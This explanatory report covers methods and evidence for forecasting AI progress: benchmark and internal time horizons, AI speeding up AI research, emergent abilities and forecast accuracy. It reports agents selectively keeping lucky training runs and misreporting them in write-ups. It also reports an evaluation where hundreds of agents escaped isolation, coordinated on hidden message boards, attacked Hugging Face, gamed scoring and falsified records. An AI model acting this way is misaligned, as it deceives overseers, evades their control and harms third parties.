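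The figures Udinmwen reports range from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for complex model-serving code, which runs finished models for users. Both are technical jobs inside one company. A forecaster who applied the 46% average to both would predict nearly double the actual figure for a team that mostly writes model-serving code, and far too low a figure for a team that monitors training runs.

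OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original set. People disagree about how to interpret the difference.

### Naam's argument and three replies

Naam argues that forecasters should now rely on such internal data instead of benchmark trends. His ratio of 33 between benchmark and internal horizons at 80% success is based on OpenAI's own models, whose performance on METR's tasks he estimates from their ECI scores. The same calculation for Google gives 41. He also compares each company's internal horizon with that of the best model available anywhere on 1 September 2026, whose 80% horizon he puts at 26.7 hours. This gives ratios of 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, which imply internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

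The first reply is that the ECI may be the wrong index for the conversion. An error in it could change the ratio, since a doubling of the horizon corresponds to only about four points. But a factor of 33 is about five doublings, so to account for the whole ratio the index would have to be wrong by about 20 points, the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. METR's measurements provide a rough check. In November METR put the horizons of recent models at about a working week, presumably at 50% success. If their 80% horizons are shorter by a factor of 5.5, as GPT-5's was, they are about seven hours, or 36 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. That supports the ratio of 33. It counts against the ratios of 133 and 177, because even 133 implies an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, and so a 50% horizon of almost four working weeks.

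Others reply that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies that supplied the data. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed gives this some support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval as 1.3 to 3 times and stresses that companies' internal models are stronger than their public ones. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Even if Anthropic is ahead, that does not explain the gap between results on METR's tasks and on employees' tasks. A stronger model should do better on both, and Naam's lower ratios compare each model with itself. Anthropic's agents may well manage more than 12 minutes of real work at 80% success,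 but the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

The reply about impossible tasks weakens the figure of 33 much more. Employees sometimes ask for things that nobody could deliver, such as a repair to a system the agent has no permission to open. Suppose that 10% of tasks at every length are impossible. An agent then has to complete 89% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall, and on a curve as steep as GPT-5's, its measured 80% horizon would be too short by a factor of 2.3. If 15% are impossible, the factor is 5.4. At 19% it is almost 40, which is more than enough to explain the gap with OpenAI, and at 20% or more no agent could have an 80% horizon.

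Impossible tasks make far less difference at 50% success. Even if 19% of tasks were impossible, the measured horizon would be too short by a factor of only 1.8. OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests an internal 50% horizon of two or three hours, while METR's working week is 13 to 20 times as long. Correcting for impossible tasks would therefore leave most of that gap. OpenAI could find out how many tasks are impossible by giving people a sample of the same tasks, much as METR gave its maintainers human-written code.

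Part of the remaining gap may arise because insiders work faster than newcomers. If OpenAI measures tasks by the time its own researchers would need, and they are 5 to 18 times faster than newcomers, this could account for most or even all of the gap at 50%. Naam would still be right that METR's hours should not be read as an employee's working hours, but the gap would reflect insiders' speed more than any special weakness of agents in real conditions.

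The ratios at 80% are also fragile because both internal horizons lie between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks hardly get harder as they get longer. If employees' tasks follow the same pattern, a small improvement could raise OpenAI's internal horizon from 12 minutes to 30 and cut the ratio from 33 to 13.

### Checking a forecast that relies on a benchmark

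A forecaster can start by comparing levels and growth rates separately, because differences in each lead to different errors. If horizons at work are one thirty-third of those in tests and both double every 110 days, horizons at work stay five doublings, or about 18 months, behind. If horizons at work instead double only every 220 days, the ratio of test horizons to work horizons grows from 33 to about 100 within a year. There is good evidence that levels differ, but the evidence that growth rates differ is weak and mixed.

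In the maintainer study, the acceptance rate rose by 9.6 percentage points a year less than the automatic score, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR included only models that led the field at release. Percentage points also make the comparison unfair, because the same gain in log-odds adds fewer points to a low score than to one near 50%. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. However, the rise from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours is a gain of 1.05 in log-odds. Using GPT-5's slope, that equals 1.8 doublings of the horizon in seven months, or one every 116 days, which is close to METR's rate. Both findings could be correct if agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones.

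Both sides of a comparison must use the same success rate. Comparing METR's working week at 50% with OpenAI's 12 minutes at 80% would give a ratio of 200, mostly because the success rates differ. Which rate to use depends on how much harm a failure would do. The 50% horizon may be the relevant one for a programmer who reviews everything and can discard a bad attempt. But a bank that lets an agent change customers' accounts needs a success rate well above 80%, and neither METR's horizons nor Naam's comparison provides a figure for that.

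Success rates also depend on who chose the tasks. METR chose its test tasks partly because a program could score them. Employees choose what to give an agent, and their choices change as they learn what it can do. Suppose employees give an agent 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, and it succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones. Its overall success rate is 74%. A better agent succeeds on 95% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, so employees give it 80 hard tasks and only 20 easy ones, and the overall rate falls to 51%. A company's recorded success rate can therefore fall even when agents get better at both easy and hard tasks. It can also overstate agents' abilities if employees stop giving them tasks that agents usually fail.

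Data from real use help forecasters because they cover work that someone wanted done. Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes that OpenAI merged into the public code of Codex, its coding agent, between April 2025 and June 2026. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed to reproduce each change. On a small but growing share of active days, a contributor's output for the day would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours. OpenAI had accepted all of this code into a working product, which is a stricter standard than passing a test. But the hours are AI models' estimates, and people working with agents produced the output. The data also include only successes, so estimating an agent's success rate would require knowing how many changes contributors began and gave up.

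## Allowing for AI that speeds up AI research

Anyone who extends a trend in time horizons assumes that research will keep improving agents at the same rate. But agents now do part of that research. If horizons double every 110 days, they grow about tenfold in a year. If capabilities improved twice as fast, horizons would double every 55 days and grow about a hundredfold in a year. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how much agents speed up research, and whether better agents will speed it up further.

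### A growth equation

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, which doubles when a developer can train an equally good model with half the computing power. A simple equation for its growth rate g is

g = k × L^0.55 × C^0.45 / A^r,

where L is research labour, C is computing power for experiments, k is a constant and r sets how quickly ideas become harder to find. The exponents are a rough estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, which Kwa (2026) uses in an analysis of Anthropic. They add up to one, so doubling both labour and computing power doubles the rate of progress. A^r pulls the other way, because researchers find the easy improvements first.

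Suppose r is 0.5. Each time A quadruples, A^0.5 doubles, so maintaining the same rate of progress takes twice the input. Companies can provide this without help from agents by hiring people and buying chips. If the number of researchers grows by half each year and computing power triples, the combined input roughly doubles, which is enough for A to grow exponentially, quadrupling every year.

Now suppose that agents make every researcher 3.5 times as productive and never improve. Since 3.5^0.55 is about 2, progress is twice as fast at first. But researchers also use up the easy ideas twice as fast, and with these numbers, after one year progress is only a third faster than it was before the agents arrived. The acceleration lasts only if uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work, keeps rising.

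Better agents should provide more uplift. The table uses three invented rates of increase and assumes the company stops hiring and buying chips, so any further growth in input comes from agents.

| Rise in uplift each time A quadruples | First quadrupling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 3.5-fold | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 6.6-fold | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months |

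If uplift doesn't rise, progress gradually stalls. If it rises 3.5-fold, this exactly offsets the growing difficulty, and growth stays exponential. If it rises 6.6-fold, each quadrupling takes 29% less time than the one before, so the equation implies infinitely many quadruplings within 3.4 years. In reality, something would stop this growth, but it could be very fast until then. Forecasters call this scenario a software-only singularity because it needs no additional chips.

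Weaker feedback still speeds up growth if the company keeps hiring and buying chips. If rising uplift offset half of the growing difficulty, the inputs that made A quadruple each year would instead make it grow 16-fold each year, which is faster but still exponential.

### Faster staff and faster progress

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI now makes overall progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. In the equation, making staff 1.7 times as productive has a much smaller effect, multiplying g by only 1.7^0.55, or 1.34, because faster staff still have the same chips for their experiments.

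Software is also only one source of better models. Capability depends on effective compute, which is software efficiency multiplied by the computing power used in training. If each contributes half of the growth in effective compute, software that improves 34% faster makes overall progress only 17% faster. To make overall progress 1.7 times as fast, software would have to improve 2.4 times as fast, which would take an uplift of about 4.9.

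Cotra makes a similar calculation for a doubling of overall progress. She thinks software would have to improve two to three times as fast, allowing for uncertainty about AI's share of the speed-up. She gives labour and experiments equal weight, so the uplift needed is the square of that software speed-up, or four to nine. The remaining ideas are harder after some months of faster progress, and she thinks the figure today may be about ten. Kwa gets only 3.5 because he applies Greenblatt's formula to AI research and development as a whole and does not treat training compute as a separate source of progress.

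A tenfold uplift in this sense is worth more than having ten times as many staff, because a larger staff would have to coordinate with one another. Cotra compares it to a time warp in which each researcher gets ten days for every day that passes outside.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on the size of the speed-up comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

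The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

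A single jump can also look like a faster trend. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit one jump, at Claude Mythos, with no change in the rate of progress, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. The difference matters for a forecast because a jump raises capability once, while a steeper slope raises it by more every year.

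METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Hiring is one candidate. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted by METR mentioned it, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Reasoning models are a less likely explanation because they arrived during the period METR used as its baseline, though Epoch AI found that they drove an earlier acceleration on three of four measures of capability.

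Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted evidence that it said could help other developers, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Publishing this evidence might not have settled the matter, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

### Estimating uplift from code and surveys

Another way to check METR's conclusion is to ask whether Anthropic's staff have had anything like the required uplift. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa converts this into an uplift with the formula

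U = M^β,

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is one half, U is the square root of 8, or 2.83. The formula assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before and that AI helps with nothing except coding.

Kwa's estimate hardly depends on how easily code can replace other research work, staying between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would write eight times as much of it only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which would free a lot of time for other work. If it is a good substitute, they would spend most of their day coding, so a smaller speed-up would produce the same amount of code.

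Line counts are a bigger problem, because AI may write longer code for the same purpose, and people ask it for programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. When Kwa corrects for this and assumes that AI helps less with high-stakes code, he gets an uplift of about two. His central estimate is 2.5, roughly half of what a 1.7-fold acceleration would require. But his data end in June and he leaves out help with work other than coding, so the gap does not refute METR.

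Staff give much higher figures. In an Anthropic survey in March, the median respondent reported a fourfold increase in output, and Cotra cites informal staff reports of about 12-fold uplift from internal models. But people judge their own speedup badly. In METR's 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when their tasks had taken 19% longer. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to define precisely what it means by uplift and to explain its own estimate.

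A new trial would not easily settle the question. When METR repeated its experiment in late 2025, some developers withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. METR (2026) estimated that AI had reduced the original developers' task times by 18%, but the interval ran from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method unreliable and adds that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, so the time spent on each task is a less meaningful measure.

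### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, simulates the feedback in its AI Futures Model. Effective compute grows until AI can take over coding, which speeds up research and makes effective compute grow faster. An important milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A later milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Reaching that milestone also requires research taste, roughly the skill of choosing which experiments to run.

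The model needs an estimate of how much effective compute an automated coder requires. This estimate first came from METR's time horizons, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) admits that nobody knows which horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite one would be. Two other methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, were added in August. The second extrapolates uplift minus one, since an uplift of one means that AI makes no difference. If uplift is 1.5 and the excess over one doubles every six months, uplift reaches 2 after six months, then 3, then 5.

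A forecaster's judgement about the required horizon can move the forecast considerably. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that he had shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and had cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. On a plain exponential trend with a four-month doubling time, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

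METR's assessment of Anthropic led to a larger revision. If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, it makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). In August, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one. The group now puts AI's contribution five months ahead of its AI 2027 scenario. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up this year, of 1.15 to 1.3.

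Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. In these, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. Requiring the futures to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May as well gives later dates, because it implies slower growth between May and November. The authors compared the results with several simpler extrapolations:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
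|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste, without further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each ECI point on research uplift | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model, assuming a software-only singularity | Some time in 2027 |

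The methods agree fairly well, but partly because they share evidence. METR's report was the biggest influence on the authors' forecasts, and the self-reports behind the mid-2028 date are probably too high. All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

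The February date also assumes that METR's central estimate is correct. An unexpected measurement should make a forecaster doubt both the model and the measurement. Suppose a forecaster had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 at 4%, and METR was five times as likely to report such a figure if it was true as if it was false. The report would then raise that chance to only 17%. A forecaster who already thought the August model too cautious would end up with a much higher probability. If the figure of 1.4 for all developers is closer to the truth, the same 80% share gives a speed-up from AI of only 1.3.

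The paper examines what went wrong in the model but reaches no strong conclusions. Discarding the simulations that do not match would not correct an error in the equations that all the simulations share.

### Research without human help

Agents can speed up researchers a great deal without being able to replace them. To test directly whether agents could replace researchers, Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Researchers had recently published one such method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither agent had seen that paper or had internet access. Epoch AI measured how much of the published method's improvement over a strong baseline each agent could match.

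GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain, apparently by copying older methods, and Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckier results, and their records show they recognised this would inflate their scores. GPT-5.6 Sol left the repeats out of its write-up, and Claude Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. If people have to check every result an agent reports, uplift will be lower than the volume of the agent's work suggests.

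GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out later, had probably seen the paper in training. They did not fully solve the task either, so carrying out a known idea was also difficult. Still, the task covers only one method in one branch of machine learning. Owen and Bye also say that recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have.

Epoch AI's result is compatible with METR's. METR also found that AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers told METR of early signs that this might change soon. People at Anthropic can choose the ideas and leave most of the coding to agents. But Epoch AI's test is evidence against a superhuman AI researcher in early 2027, because such a system would also have to choose the ideas.

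### Limits on computing power

The growth equation lets a company make up for scarce chips with more labour, however scarce they become. That may be wrong, since a researcher who thinks ten times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish. One alternative is

speed of research = 2 / (1/L + 1/C),

with L and C both set to 1 at the start. Even with unlimited labour, this speed can never exceed 2C, so agents alone could at most double the pace. Yet if half of all progress comes from software, a 1.7-fold overall acceleration requires software to improve 2.4 times as fast. Anyone who believes in a limit this strict has to reject METR's estimate of AI's contribution, or think that software matters more than that. A looser limit would be compatible with the estimate and could still stop the acceleration later.

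Growth in computing power also contributes to research directly. Kwa puts this growth at a tripling each year, which multiplies research input by about 1.6. If computing power grew by only 50% each year, uplift would have to rise by an additional factor of almost 1.8 every year to compensate. Agents also need chips. Among the heaviest users at OpenAI, spending per researcher doubled in about five weeks to $7,500 a day in August, and dprkay argues that only a few more doublings are affordable even if the true cost is a tenth of that.

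Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR's analysis of particular bottlenecks is redacted.

### Forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown

People can also choose to slow research down, and an equation for labour, chips and ideas does not predict that choice, so Lifland and colleagues make their forecast conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown. Suppose the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 is 60% without a slowdown and 20% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 30%. The overall probability is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 48%, so quoting the 60% without its condition would overstate it.

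The word "substantial" also needs defining. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

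The growth equation suggests why the effect could be so small. Smaller-scale research continues during those weeks with the help of existing agents, so A keeps rising and the postponed model can use the better software. Other companies don't have to wait. A rule that kept agents out of research would reduce L, and a limit on chips would reduce C, so either could cause a much longer delay than postponing one training run. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research, which reduces L directly, but only briefly.

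Evidence of acceleration can make a slowdown more likely. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress, and Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Lifland and colleagues published their forecast with a call for an industry-wide pause. If companies or governments agree to a pause, there will be no way to test the forecast date of 2027.

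## Allowing for abilities and behaviours that trends do not show

Extending the ECI or a growth equation gives one figure for AI's overall capability, and such figures have been fairly predictable. Forecasters have been much worse at predicting when AI would acquire a particular ability, and almost nobody foresaw how agents would behave in large groups.

### Smooth totals and abrupt particulars

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) explained in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* how overall performance can improve smoothly while particular abilities appear abruptly. A language model learns by predicting text, and its loss measures how wrong its predictions are on average. When developers increase the model's size, training data and computing power together, the loss falls along a power law, which appears as a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes. Developers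 can therefore estimate the loss of a much larger model before training it.

Nobody could use the same method to estimate when a model would learn to add. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than on average over a season. Suppose that one prediction in a million concerns a sum, and that the loss on sums falls from 5 to 0.1. The average loss then falls by only about 0.000005, so the overall curve hardly changes even though the model has learned to add.

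People can also ask a model about anything, so some abilities stay unknown until someone happens to try the right input. Forecasters have no trend to extend for an ability that nobody has tested.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Wei and colleagues collected many such jumps and called the abilities emergent. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they counted an ability as emergent if models performed no better than chance up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that they found mostly smooth improvement when they plotted the same results on continuous measures, but allowed that some jumps might be real.

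Their explanation assumes that an agent gets each of a task's n steps right with probability p, and that any mistake ruins the result. The agent then completes the task with probability pⁿ. The last column of the table below gives the number of steps at which this probability falls to one half.

| Success per step | Success on a 50-step task | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 7 |
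| 0.95 | 8% | 14 |
| 0.98 | 36% | 34 |
| 0.99 | 61% | 69 |
| 0.995 | 78% | 138 |

If an agent's success rate per step rises from 0.90 to 0.99, it goes from almost never finishing a 50-step task to usually finishing it. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) points out that a curve of task success looks even more like a jump when it has few points, and GPT-3 had no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters. If a correct sum needs three correct digits, success rates of 1%, 8% and 80% on whole sums correspond to 22%, 43% and 93% per digit. The per-digit rise is still steep, but it no longer looks like an ability that appeared suddenly.

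The table also suggests how time horizons could grow exponentially, since each halving of the failure rate per step roughly doubles the number of steps an agent can manage. Real agents don't follow the formula exactly. It implies 25% success on tasks twice as long as the 50% horizon and 6% on tasks four times as long, whereas the curve METR fitted to GPT-5 gives about 36% and 24%. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and agents can repair some of their mistakes. Learning to repair mistakes can also make success rates jump. If an agent that gets 90% of steps right learns to fix nine in ten of its errors, it ends up with 99% of steps right. Its success rate on 50-step tasks then rises from 0.5% to 61%, even though its first attempts are no better.

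Scoring doesn't explain every sudden jump. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so each answer is a single choice, with no series of steps whose success rates multiply. Ganguli and colleagues report that versions of the model Gopher with under 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, where guessing would give 25%, while the version with 280 billion scored 60%. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested Schaeffer's explanation on MMLU by replacing accuracy with two continuous measures, the probability a model gave to the correct answer and the Brier score. On both measures, models still began to improve markedly only once their training loss fell below a threshold. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, lists other tasks where the jumps remain, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English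 translation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of measure explains only some reported cases, since researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous measures and in models' internal workings during a single training run.

Where Schaeffer's explanation holds, forecasters can track a measure that improves smoothly, such as success per step. Where a real threshold exists, a developer who knows the loss at which earlier models gained an ability can watch for that loss in new models, but outsiders usually don't know a commercial model's loss. In both cases, the jump is real for someone who needs the whole task done. If an order takes 50 steps and an agent completes only one order in 200, a firm has no use for it, even if its success per step has been improving steadily.

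### Predicting agents' scores from simpler tests

If one general factor underlies many abilities, a forecaster can predict that factor first and then use it to estimate the score on a harder test. Ruan and colleagues found in 2024 that a single weighted combination of benchmark scores accounts for about 80% of the differences between models. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) built on this in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* to predict how well agents would do. Their general measure was either Ruan's combination or a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers.

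One forecast used a straight line to predict a general measure of capability from the release dates of leading models, and then a logistic curve to predict the benchmark score from that measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the general measure rises by 100 points a year and every 50 points add one to the log-odds of success. A benchmark on which the best model scores 27% today would reach 50% in six months and 73% in a year.

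Pimpale and colleagues tested several ways of forecasting scores on 38 older models by hiding the later results. Predicting scores directly from release dates gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. Predicting Elo ratings first, then scores from those ratings, reduced the error to 9.5 points. Using the combination of benchmarks in place of Elo reduced it to 8.2. They chose Elo for their forecasts because nearly every leading model had a rating. But some of their test periods lasted only two months, so the results are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be.

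In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast that by January 2026 agents would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified with simple scaffolding and 87% with the best available. Scaffolding made a large difference, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with their own and 62% with the best published one. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast for the best agents was about six points too high. Pimpale and colleagues had expected any error to be in the other direction, because their data came mostly from models built before reasoning models.

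Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks in machine learning, seems to have been too slow. They expected a score of 0.73 in January 2026 and a score of 1, the expert baseline, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. But AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* reports a METR result from the first half of 2025 in which OpenAI's o4-mini, given 32 hours in total, beat the median human expert on average across five tasks. This is only a loose check, since the median expert's score need not equal 1 and the result covers five of the seven tasks. Still, the method appears to have missed on this benchmark after coming close on another. Pimpale and colleagues cite a similar finding by Owen, who in 2024 could predict models' total score on a large collection of tasks but not their scores on individual tasks.

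Agents may also be harder to predict from simple tests than chatbots. *Towards Tractable and High-Resolution Agent Capability Forecasting*, a research proposal, argues that agents must cope with contradictory information and changing surroundings, and that their abilities interact, so that more persistence can mean less creativity. Developers may also train newer models more heavily on code, which would change how the general measure relates to a particular score. The proposal suggests reading the records of failed attempts, counting each kind of failure and forecasting each count separately. This would let a forecaster see the steps behind an all-or-nothing score, but someone would have to define the kinds of failure and label them consistently.

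### The surprise in mathematics

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews one survey and finds that the median forecasts for AI research and development benchmarks were mostly accurate. Early forecasts for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, were too low. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 24% on it by the end of 2024, which was higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before o3's results came out.

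Forecasts of when AI would solve famous unsolved problems were decades too late. In December 2024, the research project AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the researchers' median forecast for when AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize rank was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. One is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. A mathematician at Anthropic proved it with the company's AI, Claude, in November 2026.

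The median answer of 2054 was 28 years too late. It was also later than the estimate from a year before, when researchers in the 2023 survey expected such a solution in 27 years, or around 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a closer forecast, in which the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The wording of these questions matters because people helped with the 2026 proof. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that researchers still choose the problems and supply the initial strategies. Someone who insisted on a solution without human help might not count the Riemann hypothesis, but few of the people who answered 2054 can have expected AI to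 prove it in 2026, even with human help.

Todd had given only a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027. He expected slower progress on FrontierMath and thought that finding new ideas might be much harder for AI than solving difficult problems with known answers. The gap between the two is large. AI had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026, but *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that only ten of the 49 open problems in a companion set had solutions by autumn, five found by AI alone and five by people working with AI.

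Todd's forecast failed anyway, because the first success depends on the most favourable case, not the typical one. Suppose there are 100 famous open problems and AI has a 0.1% chance of solving each. The chance that it solves at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. If the chance for each problem rises to 1%, the chance of solving at least one rises to 63%, although AI would still fail on about 99% of them. A long task is unlikely to succeed because every step has to succeed and their probabilities multiply, but here one success is enough.

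Forecasters also cannot assume that AI will reach the most important problems last. People and AI had solved 6 of the 22 open problems in *Calabi-Yau at 50* that ranked as moderately interesting, 2 of the 18 solid results, 1 of the 6 major advances and 1 of the 3 breakthroughs. These numbers are small, but the share solved does not fall steadily as importance rises. A problem can be famous because many people have failed to solve it with the methods they know, and AI might find another method.

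There was some evidence before November. In May, after AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) recorded a mathematician's bet that progress would not level off and that AI would soon solve many more problems. The bet was a judgement based on one striking proof. Even in October, *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) found that First Proof, probably the best benchmark for research mathematics, had not run long enough for meaningful extrapolation.

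### Agents in groups

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago computer scientists said two things would persuade them to take warnings about AI seriously: AI solving Millennium problems, and agents breaking out of containment and conspiring to hack websites. The second happened in July 2026.

During an OpenAI evaluation of cybersecurity skills, the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour, and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) in August. About 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

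In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, lists what she got wrong. She knew that an attack had taken place, but expected that a few agents had escaped separately and perhaps left each other an occasional note. Instead, they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. She thought they were trying to get the answers to their tasks, but most were trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could defeat it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and some tried to falsify the records of what they had done.

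No capability trend would have revealed this. Six months earlier, publicly known cases of cheating typically involved a single agent altering a test or looking up an answer, and nobody had measured over time how well agents cooperate in cheating. Yet the incident does not seem to have been a fluke, since the investigators found several message boards, including one that agents had set up five hours before the main one and that never caught on. A forecaster might reasonably expect agents in those conditions to find some way to communicate, but not be able to say which channel would attract hundreds of them.

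Cotra thinks another jump of this size could lead agents to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company, and that the best agents would probably be capable of it within six months. The forecast about capability can draw on trends, but how strongly agents would be inclined to do it is much less certain, because nobody can predict the size or timing of the next jump from one incident.

### Experiments on how cheating spreads

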